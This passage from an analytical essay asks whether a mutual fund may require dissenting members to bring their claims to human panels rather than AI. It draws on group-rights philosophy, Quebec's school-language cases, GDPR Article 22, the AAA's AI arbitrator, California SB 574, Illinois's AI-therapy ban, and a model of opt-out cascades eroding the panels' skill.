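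A member can't escape every obligation just by denying that the panels are a benefit. Klosko asks whether there are strong, reasonable grounds for thinking that members regard the good as necessary, or should. By that test, a man who dismisses the threat of a massacre would still have to serve. Klosko would release anyone who can't be shown to benefit enough, but he expects such people to be rare and their circumstances peculiar. In the fund, they might be fairly common and their circumstances ordinary, because reasonable people disagree about the value of human panels but not about the value of preventing a massacre.

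### What the fund would have to show

The fund needs evidence that the panels protect something important before it can ask the dissenting members to accept 100 more wrong decisions a year. It could show that its AI supplier might fail or raise its prices sharply, and that only working panels could then take over. The panels would also have to be able to do the job. Klosko thinks the defenders of the Alamo, a Texan fort that a Mexican army surrounded in 1836, could not have obliged an unwilling man to stay, because resistance had so little chance of success. If too few members volunteer to keep the panels going, the fund has no better claim on the dissenting members than the defenders had on that man.

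The burden must also be proportionate to the benefit, and Klosko thinks the benefit must obviously outweigh the burden. Avoiding a serious risk that 10,000 people will have nobody to judge their claims might justify 100 wrong decisions a year, but affection for the panels would hardly justify refusing even a few people their rent money.

The fund would also have to share the burden evenly. Under a single rule for everyone, members of a branch whose panels err twice as often as the others' would still bear more than their share. A member who benefits very little from the panels would also give up as much accuracy as one who values them highly, which conflicts with Simmons's view of a fair share.

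Finally, the fund must show that no less burdensome means would work. If the panels could stay skilled by hearing only the willing members' claims, or those and a few of the dissenting members' claims, the fund would be asking dissenting members to accept wrong decisions without protecting anyone.

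## How far a group right can bind the group's own members

The fund might try to avoid weighing burdens against benefits by appealing directly to its right to human judgment. It could argue that its members must respect this right, just as a software company must, and so have to bring their claims to the panels.

But a right holds against a particular party. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in the 1910s that one party's right pairs with another party's duty. The fund's right might give a software company a duty not to rule on members' cases without the fund's agreement. Authority over members is what Hohfeld called a power, the ability to give people new duties. A country can have a right not to be annexed by its neighbours even if its government has no power to tell citizens which language to speak at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it commonplace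 to hold that a people has a collective right to govern itself, but only within the limits of individuals' human rights.

### Protection from outsiders and restrictions on members

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka made this difference central to his defence of minority rights. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Will Kymlicka* describes his distinction between external protections, which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, and internal restrictions, which limit the group's own members, usually to protect the group from the effects of dissent. Kymlicka defends many external protections but is reluctant to allow internal restrictions.

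In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998), Kymlicka argues that individual rights alone don't protect national minorities such as the Catalans and the Sami. A government can move settlers into a minority's homeland, redraw its boundaries or close its schools even if every member keeps the right to vote and speak freely. He would therefore add rights to land, self-government and language. He also wants checks on the minority's leaders, who can oppress members as badly as the majority can.

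Suppose an employer that pays half of the fund's contributions demands that an AI decide every claim to save money, or the state orders all mutual funds to install a certified AI system. The 7,500 members who want panels would lose them because of an outsider's decision, and the fund could resist by claiming an external protection. A dissenting member who wants an AI to decide her own claim isn't imposing AI on anyone else, so the fund could have a strong right against the employer without having any against her.

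One rule can restrict both outsiders and the group's own members. The European Union's ban on letting software suspend couriers' accounts stops platforms from imposing the software, but also stops couriers from choosing it. Lawmakers could have let couriers ask for it. They might have had a good reason not to, since a platform could press couriers to ask by offering faster pay to those who did. If the fund's members face no such pressure, the fund can't use this reason to defend a rule without exceptions.

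A minority that can't get the larger society to protect its lands and institutions may also restrict its own members, because they are the only people it controls. Kymlicka takes this explanation from the legal philosopher Denise Réaume. The fund could be in the same position if it failed to stop the employer from demanding AI. Forcing the dissenting members to use the panels would then make up for the employer's failure to respect a protection by burdening people who had done nothing to weaken it.

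Kymlicka's objection to internal restrictions may apply less strongly to the fund, however. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he was mainly worried about groups that use public power to limit basic civil and political liberties, for example by forbidding members to change religion. He set aside ordinary civic duties such as taxes and jury service, and he accepted that private associations may set terms of membership. Having to take a dental bill to a panel is more like jury service than a ban on conversion. The fund's rule is an internal restriction in the broad sense, but a fairly mild one for most members.

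### Goods that people can only enjoy together

Réaume's own theory seems at first to offer the fund more. She argues that group rights are rights to participatory goods, which each person can enjoy only if others enjoy them too. Friendship, team games and lively parties are participatory goods, but clean air isn't, because it benefits me whether or not it benefits you. Réaume holds that if anyone has a right to a participatory good, it must be a group. For example, only an orchestra can have a right to play as an orchestra, though a violinist may have an individual right to join in.

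According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Réaume denies that a group's right to its language as a participatory good entitles it to make reluctant members speak it, because that would place too heavy a burden on them. Some participatory goods, such as a party, also exist only when people take part willingly, so a group can't secure them by force. The rights Réaume has in mind are held against outsiders, who must not interfere with the good and may have to provide resources that help the group enjoy it.

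How well this applies to the fund depends on which good the panels provide. Belonging to a community that judges its own affairs looks like a participatory good, and it would mean much less if a quarter of the members appeared before the panels only because they had to. An unwilling claimant might also say as little as possible about her illness, leaving the panel with little evidence and poor practice at judging. Nobody would want a panel whose members were forced to serve and resented it.

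The fund's ability to take over if its AI fails is more like a sea wall, which protects people whether or not they wanted it built. A claim from a reluctant member can still give a panel useful practice. For this good, Réaume's argument largely doesn't depend on participants being willing, and the fund has to consider only the burden on unwilling members.

That burden is much lighter than having to speak a language all day, but it isn't trivial for someone who has to describe a miscarriage to her neighbours, or who loses rent money because the panel makes a mistake that the AI would have avoided. Réaume's argument shows that a right to the panels doesn't automatically include a right to have other people bring their claims to them. But it leaves open whether the fund could require this if the burden were small and the panels greatly needed those claims.

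### Members who do not share the interest

On the corporate conception, the fund holds its right as an organisation, whatever individual members want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry that when a group has standing of its own, its members' separate wills may not count at all, rather than being considered and overridden. A dissenting member would then have no objection that the fund needed to answer.

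Some philosophers who accept corporate rights avoid this result by limiting them. Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that groups should have only rights that benefit individual people. Dwight Newman requires a group's demands on its members to serve those members' interests, although he allows that people's interests as members sometimes matter more than their interests as individuals. The fund's demand on the former panel member who values a fund with working panels could meet Newman's test, because she may gain more from the panels than she loses by using them. The member who joined for the low fees gains almost nothing, so the fund can't make the demand of her if it has to serve each member it binds. If the demand only has to serve the members overall, the fund can make it, but owes her an explanation of why she should bear the loss.

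On the collective conception, it isn't clear whether the low-fee member is one of the right's holders. Raz's conditions suggest that the group exists first and that everyone in it might count. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the shared interest defines the group, which could leave her out.

Suppose the low-fee member counts as a holder of the right. Someone can have an interest in a thing without wanting it, as a smoker has an interest in healthy lungs. The panels might protect her if the AI failed, even though she thinks they are a waste of money. In a dispute with the employer, the fund could count her among the 10,000 people with a stake in the panels. But forcing her to go before a panel for the sake of that interest would be paternalistic.

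Now suppose the low-fee member belongs to the fund but not to the group that has the right. The right then holds against her as it does against the employer. Réaume allows rights against outsiders, but outsiders only have to avoid interfering with the group and don't have to take part. The low-fee member mustn't intimidate panel members or destroy their records, but she may take her own claim elsewhere, because refusing to participate doesn't prevent the others from using the panels.

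So the right itself does not oblige her to bring her claim on either reading. The fund could still argue that losing many claims would amount to interference, because the panels would stop working. It would then have to show that this was likely and that each person who left shared responsibility for it.

The encyclopedia also gives the example of a single citizen with a right that his nation govern itself. He would have a right over his compatriots' lives that they lacked over his. The fund avoids such blatant inequality because its rule sends everyone's claims to the panels. Every member gets the same right to the others' participation, but in practice the dissenting members, who don't want the panels, have no use for it.

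### The case for binding members

Groups bind their members all the time. A tennis club can require white clothes and make everyone pay an annual fee, and a church can fix the form of its services, even if some members voted against these rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group's right to make collective decisions that bind its members individually is simply a description of democracy. If every internal restriction needed the consent of each person it affected, a group could hardly decide anything.

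This is a good reply to anyone who thinks internal restrictions are always wrong. But it bases the fund's authority on its members' agreement to decide things together, so it matters what that agreement covers. People who join a tennis club accept its dress code on court without giving the club a say in what they wear to work. Someone who joined the fund to insure against illness has plainly accepted rules about fees and evidence. Whether she also agreed to help preserve a tradition of human judgment depends on what the fund told her, and a member who joined before AI could decide claims may never have considered the question.

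Jürgen Habermas considers group rights legitimate when they protect a group from discrimination by other groups, but not when they preserve the group against its own members. The philosopher David Ingram thinks protection and preservation are too closely linked to separate this way. Members who abandon a shared practice can threaten a group's identity just as outsiders can, and the group may be unable to tell the two threats apart. He adds that liberal democracies limit their own citizens' rights when those rights conflict with other people's.

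Ingram holds that a legitimate group may limit its members' rights, but not suspend them, if it gives dissenters a reasonable opportunity to leave. The fund could meet these conditions. Sending a member's claim to a panel limits her choice of judge, while forbidding her to consult an AI about anything would come closer to suspending that choice. The fund would find it harder to show that AI decisions endanger its identity. If human judgment is only how it happens to settle claims, a member who prefers another method threatens its identity no more than one who prefers email to post. A religious community whose elders have judged disputes for centuries has a much better argument, although its members may find it far harder to leave.

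### Leaving the group

Arguments for binding members rely heavily on the members' ability to leave. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a "pure liberal" view on which people may bind themselves as tightly as they like, as in a monastery, if they force nobody to join and anyone can get out. Chandran Kukathas defended a version of this view in 1992. He treats cultural communities as voluntary associations whose authority depends on their members' acquiescence. In his view, individuals have a fundamental right to leave, and a wider society must be open to them when they do. A community that respects this right need not be liberal internally.

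Leslie Green objected in 1994 that being able to leave doesn't make staying voluntary. Giving up a religion or a culture can mean losing one's family and most of what gives life meaning, so someone may stay without accepting how the group treats them. Green thinks such people, whom he calls internal minorities, keep their rights against the group. Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and grow up believing that they have no life elsewhere. Okin also pointed out that many women want to stay and be treated fairly.

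*Cultural Rights and Internal Minorities* examines Pueblo Indians who became Protestants and came into conflict with their community's norms. The article criticises both liberal and communitarian accounts for assuming that each person identifies with only one cultural community. These converts were both Pueblo and Protestant, and choosing between obeying and leaving would have meant giving up one of the two. A dissenting member may face a milder version of this choice if she feels loyal to the fund and also trusts AI. She could act on that trust by leaving, but she would have to give up the organisation she has supported for twenty years.

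For a healthy member of 30, the fund is much more like a tennis club than a culture, because she could switch to an ordinary insurer in an afternoon. A member of 58 with a heart condition might find that no insurer will cover her at a price she can pay, which would make the fund nearly impossible for her to leave. A town or a union that controls access to jobs would trap more people.

Using members' freedom to leave to defend the rule also creates a tension, because the rule protects the panels only if most dissenters stay. Suppose the fund tells its 2,500 dissenting members to accept the panels or leave, and 1,000 leave. The panels lose 1,000 claims, just as they would have if the fund had let those members use an AI, and the fund also loses their contributions. If the other dissenters stay because they value the fund enough to put up with a panel, their freedom to leave makes the rule easier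 to justify. But if they are too ill to get insurance elsewhere, the fund can't use that freedom to justify the rule, even though the panels still receive their claims.

The fund also has to watch who benefits from its rule. Scholars of minorities within minorities warn that group rights can strengthen an established elite at the expense of women, reformers and others with little power. Long-serving panel members may be defending their own position even if they sincerely believe they are defending the fund's traditions. Kymlicka is wary of elites who claim to speak for a whole group, and he wants impartial bodies to hear complaints. He notes that American Indian leaders have objected to review by the federal Supreme Court, which helped justify the conquest of their peoples. He says many of them would accept international review of their own conduct if it also covered their treaty rights.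 A dissenting member of the fund likewise needs someone outside the panels to hear complaints about them, though the fund could reasonably refuse to give that role to the AI's supplier.

### English schools in Quebec

French speakers are the majority in Quebec but a minority in Canada, and the province has limited access to English schools since 1974. Before then, parents could legally choose either language, and a 1969 statute had confirmed this. The 1974 rules required children to pass a language test to enter an English school. The tests proved hard to run, and in 1977 the Charter of the French Language replaced them with a rule based mainly on family history. Children had to attend school in French unless, for example, a parent had gone to an English elementary school in Quebec. In 1984, the Supreme Court found these exceptions too narrow under section 23 of the new Canadian Charter of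 Rights and Freedoms, which also protects parents taught in English elsewhere in Canada. Quebec amended the exceptions in 1993.

Eight families challenged that version in *Gosselin (Tutor of) v. Quebec (Attorney General)*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2005. Most of the parents had attended French schools in Quebec, and they wanted publicly funded English schooling for their children. They relied on Quebec's human rights law, which forbids discrimination based on language. They argued that equality required the province to admit every child to its English schools, but they lost in all three courts.

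The Supreme Court's main reason was that section 23 deliberately gives special schooling rights to the English-speaking minority in Quebec and to French-speaking minorities elsewhere. A general right to equality couldn't undo that compromise, because no part of the constitution ranks above another. The judges also worried that French-speaking pupils outside Quebec could be assimilated in their own schools if too many English-speaking pupils enrolled. In Quebec, they said, English schools should not undermine the majority's wish to protect French.

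This ruling gives the fund little support. The families wanted to enter institutions that the constitution had set aside for another group, and the judges treated the majority's wish to protect French as an additional consideration. They did not hold that French speakers, as a group, have a right to have one another's children attend French schools.

The philosopher Charles Taylor came closer to defending such a right in his 1992 essay *The Politics of Recognition*. He argued that Quebec's policy aimed to ensure that future generations would still think of themselves as French speakers, and not just to keep French available to people who already wanted it. In his view, a liberal society can pursue such a goal if it respects those who don't share it and protects fundamental liberties such as free speech and religious freedom. He thought a government could restrict less important privileges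 for good public reasons, and that Quebec could be liberal on these terms.

Habermas replied that nobody can preserve a culture as conservationists preserve a species. He argued that a culture survives when its members find it convincing enough to carry on, and that guaranteeing its survival would take away their freedom to refuse it. Taylor's distinction supports the fund, because choosing an AI judge for a dental bill is hardly a fundamental liberty. But the dissenting members can cite Habermas, since the fund wants to keep a practice alive partly by denying them the chance to show that they no longer find it convincing.

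Some parents got round the law by enrolling a child for a short time in a private school that took no public money, and so could teach in English, then using that time to claim a place in a public English school. Quebec responded in 2002 by refusing to count any time spent in these private schools. In the 2009 Nguyen case, the Supreme Court of Canada declared this provision invalid, suspended the declaration for a year and sent the families' files back for review. The judges accepted that Quebec could try to stop the practice, but they found a complete refusal excessive and required officials to look at each child's whole schooling.

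The fund's position resembles Quebec's in some ways. One family choosing an English school has no noticeable effect on the future of French, and one claim sent to an AI has none on the panels, but thousands of such choices might. Boileau, writing about collective rights in liberal theory, observes that no member of a language group wants to be the only one making sacrifices to maintain the language. A French-speaking mother could want English schooling for her own daughter and still support a rule for everyone, as the former panel member does in the fund. The alternative is also very attractive in both cases, since English opens up jobs across the continent and an AI may be faster and more accurate than a panel.

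But a language needs far more people than a panel does. Kymlicka cites evidence that a language community can last across generations only if it is numerically dominant in some territory and its language is the language of opportunity there. No comparable evidence shows that a fund needs nearly all its members' claims to keep its panels skilled. French schooling also turns the child into a French speaker, who can use the language with others and pass it on. A hearing gives practice in judging to other people, not to the claimant, and the fund might be able to find that practice elsewhere.

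The burdens also differ. The fund's rule takes less time, since a hearing lasts a few hours and Quebec's rule shapes years of a child's education. But parents choose schools for children, whose own interests are partly the state's responsibility, while the dissenting members are adults deciding about themselves. Quebec's families could also pay for a private English school and get the education they wanted, whereas a member who paid an AI to judge her claim would still need a panel's approval before the fund gave her any money.

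## How current law treats people who ask for an AI decision

Whether a member of the fund could have an AI decide her claim would depend on where she lived and what kind of decision it was. European data protection law would let her consent to an AI decision if the fund offered one. A leading American arbitration body will have an AI draft a decision if both sides agree. In Illinois, nobody may offer therapy by AI, even to a client who would prefer it.

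### Consent under the GDPR

Article 22, in the GDPR's chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if this is necessary to make or carry out a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a guide by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, treats this list as exhaustive.

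The consent exception allows an AI decision but doesn't oblige anyone to provide one. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists express consent among the cases in which automated processing "is permitted". A fund in Dublin could therefore keep its panels-only rule, and a dissenting member couldn't use Article 22 to demand an AI decision. Her consent would matter only if the fund was already willing to use the AI.

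Many of the fund's claims involve illness, and Article 22(4) sets a stricter test for sensitive data such as health records. The contract exception doesn't meet that test, so the fund would need either the member's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. If the fund's managers decided to automate every claim, any member could stop the AI from deciding an illness claim by withholding consent.

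Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, discuss the dispute over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. For a member who wants an AI decision, the main difference is that a prohibition would require her to consent first, unless another exception applied.

Thomas Helbing notes that the safeguards are mandatory even when an exception applies, so a member who consented to an AI decision and then had her claim refused could still ask for a human to intervene. She could also withdraw her consent before her next claim. The fund couldn't avoid these duties by having a panel member sign whatever the software produced, because a purely formal confirmation doesn't count as human involvement.

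The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records that Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced Article 22 there. The new articles keep the strictest conditions for decisions that use sensitive data.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have rewritten Article 22 to make clear that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would have made it easier for organisations to impose AI decisions on people who don't want them. It would have done little for people who do, because the consent exception would have stayed the same.

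The governments of the member states seem to have dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, a draft of the first compromise text no longer contained it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which covers the GDPR amendments, dates from 20 February. In April the Council was discussing a second compromise text.

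The AI part of the package moved faster. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on it on 7 May, and by June the two parts had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Eduverse lists Article 22, including its consent exception, as still in force in the EU.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and the decision is usually binding. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. Its launch notice, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limits the tool to two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses.

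The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, set out what happens in a case:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500.
2. The other side has 10 business days to agree. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and a case that the parties' contract already sends to the AAA goes to ordinary arbitration.
3. Each side submits its arguments and evidence, starting with the claimant, and the claimant may reply. Each submission has a deadline of 10 business days.
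4. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. It also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster.
6. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft and signs the final award, normally within 5 business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

It isn't obvious whether this counts as an AI decision. Under the rules, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", but the American Arbitration Association's promotional page for the tool, *AI Arbitrator*, says a human always decides the outcome. The arbitrator can reach a different conclusion from the AI, which is part of what makes a decision human. A human decision also requires the arbitrator to work through the case independently, but the parties can't check this because they never see the AI's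 draft. A party who wants AI alone to decide can't get that from the association.

The AAA puts the savings at 20–25% of time and 35–45% of costs. *International Arbitration*, a briefing from the law firm Akin Gump, reports a more ambitious projection, in which a low-value case that now takes 60 to 75 days would take 30 to 45, a time saving of 40–50%. That projection looks optimistic given the AAA's own deadlines. If both sides took all the time the rules allow, a case without a counterclaim would last at least 45 business days, or about nine weeks. To finish in 30 to 45 days, the parties would have to file early, unless the AAA counts from a later starting point.

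These figures cannot come from completed cases. In October 2025, before the launch, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed the savings to "early testing". As of March 2026, the tool had not yet issued an award, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found lawyers interested in the tool but reluctant to be the first to use it.

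Quinn Emanuel attribute the slow start partly to the need for both parties' agreement, which lets either side insist on a human. If the two sisters disputing a funeral grant came under such a rule, the one who wanted a panel would always get her way. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) can justify this default commercially, since it needs both sides to trust the result. Its June 2026 statement, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, argues that a faster process is no better if the parties don't trust it.

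### Laws that require a human arbitrator

Two parties might want software to make a binding decision in their dispute with no human involved. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires American courts to enforce arbitration agreements on the terms the parties chose, which seems to support such an arrangement. But the law professor Amy Schmitz said in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that a court might not enforce an award that no human had approved.

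Under Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, as reformed in 2011, only a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity, can be an arbitrator in a domestic case. If the parties name an organisation, it may only administer the arbitration. Two French companies therefore couldn't appoint a machine as arbitrator, even if both preferred one. But the article doesn't specify how much of the reasoning the arbitrator must do, so a human who signed an AI's draft might still satisfy it.

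California's governor approved SB 574 on 30 September 2026. Under the law, an arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). The legislature's official summary, included in that text, mentions no exception for cases where both parties want the AI. The law isn't in force yet, since most California laws signed this year take effect on 1 January 2027.

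California's Senate Bill 574 could end the use of the AI arbitrator in the state. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded from an earlier version of the bill that arbitrations based in California couldn't use the tool. The AAA could reply that its human arbitrators delegate nothing because they make the final decision, but that would be hard to reconcile with rules under which the parties accept a preliminary decision by the AI. However, David Horton, a law professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government, warned that an outright state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which would then prevail.

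Rules against delegation are also difficult to enforce. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a losing party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute, but a federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the accusation. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when an award contains no glaring errors, such as invented citations.

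### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. Under section 20, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it, and the ban expressly covers therapy by internet-based AI. Licensed professionals may not let an AI do any of the following:

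- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional doesn't review and approve
- detect emotions or mental states

Professionals may still use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping records and similar work. They need the client's consent to use it for a session that they record or transcribe. Under the act, consent must be written, informed, voluntary and revocable, and a company can't obtain it through general terms of use. The legislature didn't let clients choose AI therapy, even with consent that meets this strict standard.

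The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The ban applies to those who provide or offer therapy, so a client who confides in a chatbot at home isn't breaking it. The act also exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

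### Whom the Illinois law protects

Under Section 5, the act's purpose is to safeguard people who seek therapy by ensuring that qualified professionals deliver it. The act is meant to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. It is also meant to respect "individual choice", but the section mentions this alongside community and faith-based support, not AI.

The announced aims of Illinois's ban on AI therapy went beyond protecting patients. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that the law would protect patients and vulnerable children while "also protecting the jobs" of the state's thousands of behavioural health providers. Southern Illinois Now quotes Kyle Hillman of the state's social workers' association, who called the law a win for both "public protection and professional integrity". Both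 chambers passed the law unanimously.

Whether the law is paternalistic depends on the client and on which of these reasons is applied to her. Protecting children and adults too distressed to choose carefully is easy to defend. But the ban also covers a calm, well-informed adult who wants an AI to treat her fear of flying. The law is paternalistic towards her if the reason for stopping her is that the AI might treat her badly. If the reason is to protect therapists' jobs, the law isn't paternalistic, but she gives up her preferred treatment to protect their income.

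The act's wording suggests it is mainly meant to protect clients, since it doesn't mention jobs and ties fines to harm. But the rule that only an individual can be a licensed professional fits the profession's interests better, because even an AI that consistently outperformed human therapists couldn't qualify. If the legislature had been concerned only with quality, it could have set a standard for software to meet. It may have thought no AI was close to meeting one, in which case the ban will be harder to justify as AI improves.

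The exemption for religious counselling comes closer to recognising a group's own judgment. It lets a congregation's clergy keep counselling members in their own way without a state licence. The exemption is an external protection in Kymlicka's sense, and it doesn't oblige any member to use the clergy's counselling.

### Practice at judging

Protecting therapists' jobs might also preserve a collective capacity, because therapists who stay in work keep practising. But the Illinois act lets a therapist approve a treatment plan that an AI wrote. A therapist who always did so would keep the job and stay practised at talking to clients, but might slowly lose the ability to plan treatment. The act also does not fund training or specify how many skilled therapists the state needs.

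These rules fit the fund's problem poorly. If all 10,000 members consented to AI decisions, the GDPR would allow the fund to automate every claim. Members could still have a human intervene when they contested a result, but the GDPR would rely on the fund to have someone competent to do so. If 300 members contested results each year, the fund's panels would see only those 300 disputed claims, and the GDPR wouldn't require them to practise on any others.

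Under the American Arbitration Association's model, humans would sign all 10,000 decisions but would start each from the AI's draft. The association expects faster cases to create more work for its arbitrators, and it trains them to review AI-generated analyses. Reviewing them is a useful skill, but a panel that only ever corrected drafts might struggle to judge a claim if the AI became unavailable.

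California's ban on delegating any part of a decision would do the most to preserve the skills of the fund's panels, because they would have to work through every claim themselves. Its purpose is also the least focused on individuals. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis of the bill, cites concerns about "the integrity of the legal system", a shared good, but attributes them to lawyers and judges who relied carelessly on faulty AI output. These concerns are about bad decisions now. A court system could avoid such decisions and still lose its ability to manage without AI.

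None of these laws is meant to protect a collective capacity, and none lets a group enforce a right to human judgment against its own members. Under the GDPR, each person decides whether to consent, and state agencies or courts enforce the American bans. A group can still control the choice when it is a party to the dispute. In American labour arbitration, the union usually brings a worker's case against the employer. If the AAA extended its AI arbitrator to these cases under the same rules, the union could refuse it even if the dismissed worker preferred it.

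## How individual opt-outs can weaken collective judgment

When a member has an AI decide her dental claim, no other member is paid less or waits longer, but the panels hear one fewer claim. Losing one claim in 10,000 makes no practical difference to the panels, but losing 2,500 might, and the fund's case against opt-outs depends on this cumulative effect.

### How an opt-out affects other members

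The most direct loss is practice. Suppose the fund has 200 panel members who sit in threes to decide 10,000 claims a year, so each helps to decide 150. If 2,500 members opt out, each panel member helps to decide only about 112. The fund could keep that figure at 150 by cutting the number of panel members to 150. Those who remained would get as much practice as before, but the fund may end up with fewer skilled people.

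A smaller panel also needs fewer recruits. If members serve for ten years, the fund trains 20 new people a year to fill 200 places and 15 to fill 150. Employers may already be making a similar cut. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment fell mainly in occupations where AI automates the work, through reduced hiring rather than lower wages. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports that employment has held steady or grown where AI assists people's judgment. An opt-out is closer to automation, because the AI takes over the whole claim.

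*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) describes how a profession could eventually have too few people who can tell when an AI is wrong, as experts retire and are replaced by newcomers who skipped the usual training. The payroll research covers only the start of that process, and the rest is a conceptual argument.

Opt-outs also raise the cost of each claim the panels still hear. Suppose the fund spends $300,000 a year on training, appeals and record-keeping, however many claims the panels hear, and another $40 on each hearing. Each claim then costs $70 if the panels hear 10,000 a year, $80 if they hear 7,500, and about $95 if they hear 5,500.

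Panels learn what counts as hardship partly from one another's reasoned decisions. If 20 members a year ask for help with travel to a dying relative, the panels can work out a common view of which journeys to pay for. If a quarter of those claims go to the AI, the panels have only 15 to learn from, and the AI may apply a different view to the other five. The fund would then have two standards of hardship, only one of which its members had worked out.

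The claims that dissenting members withdraw may also differ from those that remain. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 claims are simple ones, on which the panels err 5% of the time, and 6,000 are hard ones, on which they err 20% of the time. The panels make 1,400 errors, or 14%. If the dissenting members withdraw 2,000 simple claims and 500 hard ones, the panels make 1,200 errors in 7,500 claims, or 16%. The panels judge each kind of claim as well as before, but their overall error rate rises, and beginners have half as many simple claims to learn on.

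Something similar could happen in breast screening. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* discusses having AI read the lowest-risk mammograms (breast X-rays) instead of radiologists. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists now spend most of their reading time on normal images. With fewer of these to read, they would find cancer in a larger share of images, which might keep them alert or distort their sense of what is normal.

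Opt-outs can also hide the panels' faults. If the members who leave are mainly those who expect a prejudiced panel, complaints will fall even though the prejudice remains.

### Threshold goods and universal goods

Whether a few opt-outs matter depends on what the group is trying to preserve. The panels' ability to take over if the AI fails is a threshold good, meaning that it survives as long as enough people take part. The capacity floor is the smallest number of cases that humans must decide to maintain that ability. If the fund's floor is 6,000 claims a year, 4,000 members could opt out and the panels could still take over.

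A universal good, such as everyone being answerable to the same judges, exists only if everyone takes part, so any opt-out ends it. At present the fund's treasurer and its newest member both have to explain themselves to a panel of fellow members, and a panel member who is harsh today may have to bring her own claim next year. Once one person can go to an AI instead, the members are no longer all answerable to the same judges. Training the panels better wouldn't restore this, because the loss doesn't depend on how well they judge.

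A universal good would give the fund an argument against even a single opt-out, but any group could describe any uniform practice as a universal good. If members of a different fund all paid by cheque, they could say that the first bank transfer destroyed something they had shared. The fund therefore has to explain why it matters that everyone uses the panels, apart from some members' wish that others do as they do.

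One reason is that influential members who must use the panels will want them to be good. If the treasurer can leave, she has less reason to care whether hearings are slow or unfair. This is plausible, but the harm would then depend on who leaves and how many. The panels would face less pressure to improve if all the fund's officers left than if one retired member did. If only that member left, the other 9,999 would still answer to the same judges and keep most of the benefit.

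Members may also object to opt-outs because they value a fund in which everyone has equal standing and nobody is exempt, even if exemptions would have no practical effect. An opt-out open to everyone threatens equal standing less than a privilege for officers would, since each member would have the same choice. Some members might still feel a loss, but they would have to persuade the others that it outweighs a dissenting member's reasons for opting out, such as needing rent money or not wanting to discuss a miscarriage with her neighbours.

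### A cascade in the fund

Even a threshold good is at risk if one group's departure prompts others to leave. Suppose the fund lets anyone opt out and has a capacity floor of 6,000 claims. The 2,500 dissenting members leave at once. Another 1,000 members prefer the panels but will leave if fewer than 8,000 claims remain, and a further 1,000 will leave if fewer than 7,000 remain.

| Who leaves | Number leaving | Claims left for the panels |
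|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 0 | 10,000 |
| Members who wanted an AI from the start | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Members who leave below 8,000 claims | 1,000 | 6,500 |
| Members who leave below 7,000 claims | 1,000 | 5,500 |

Only a quarter of the fund wanted AI decisions at first, but the panels still end up 500 claims below the floor. The 5,500 members who stayed no longer have working panels, and neither do the 2,000 who followed the dissenting members out but would have preferred to keep them.

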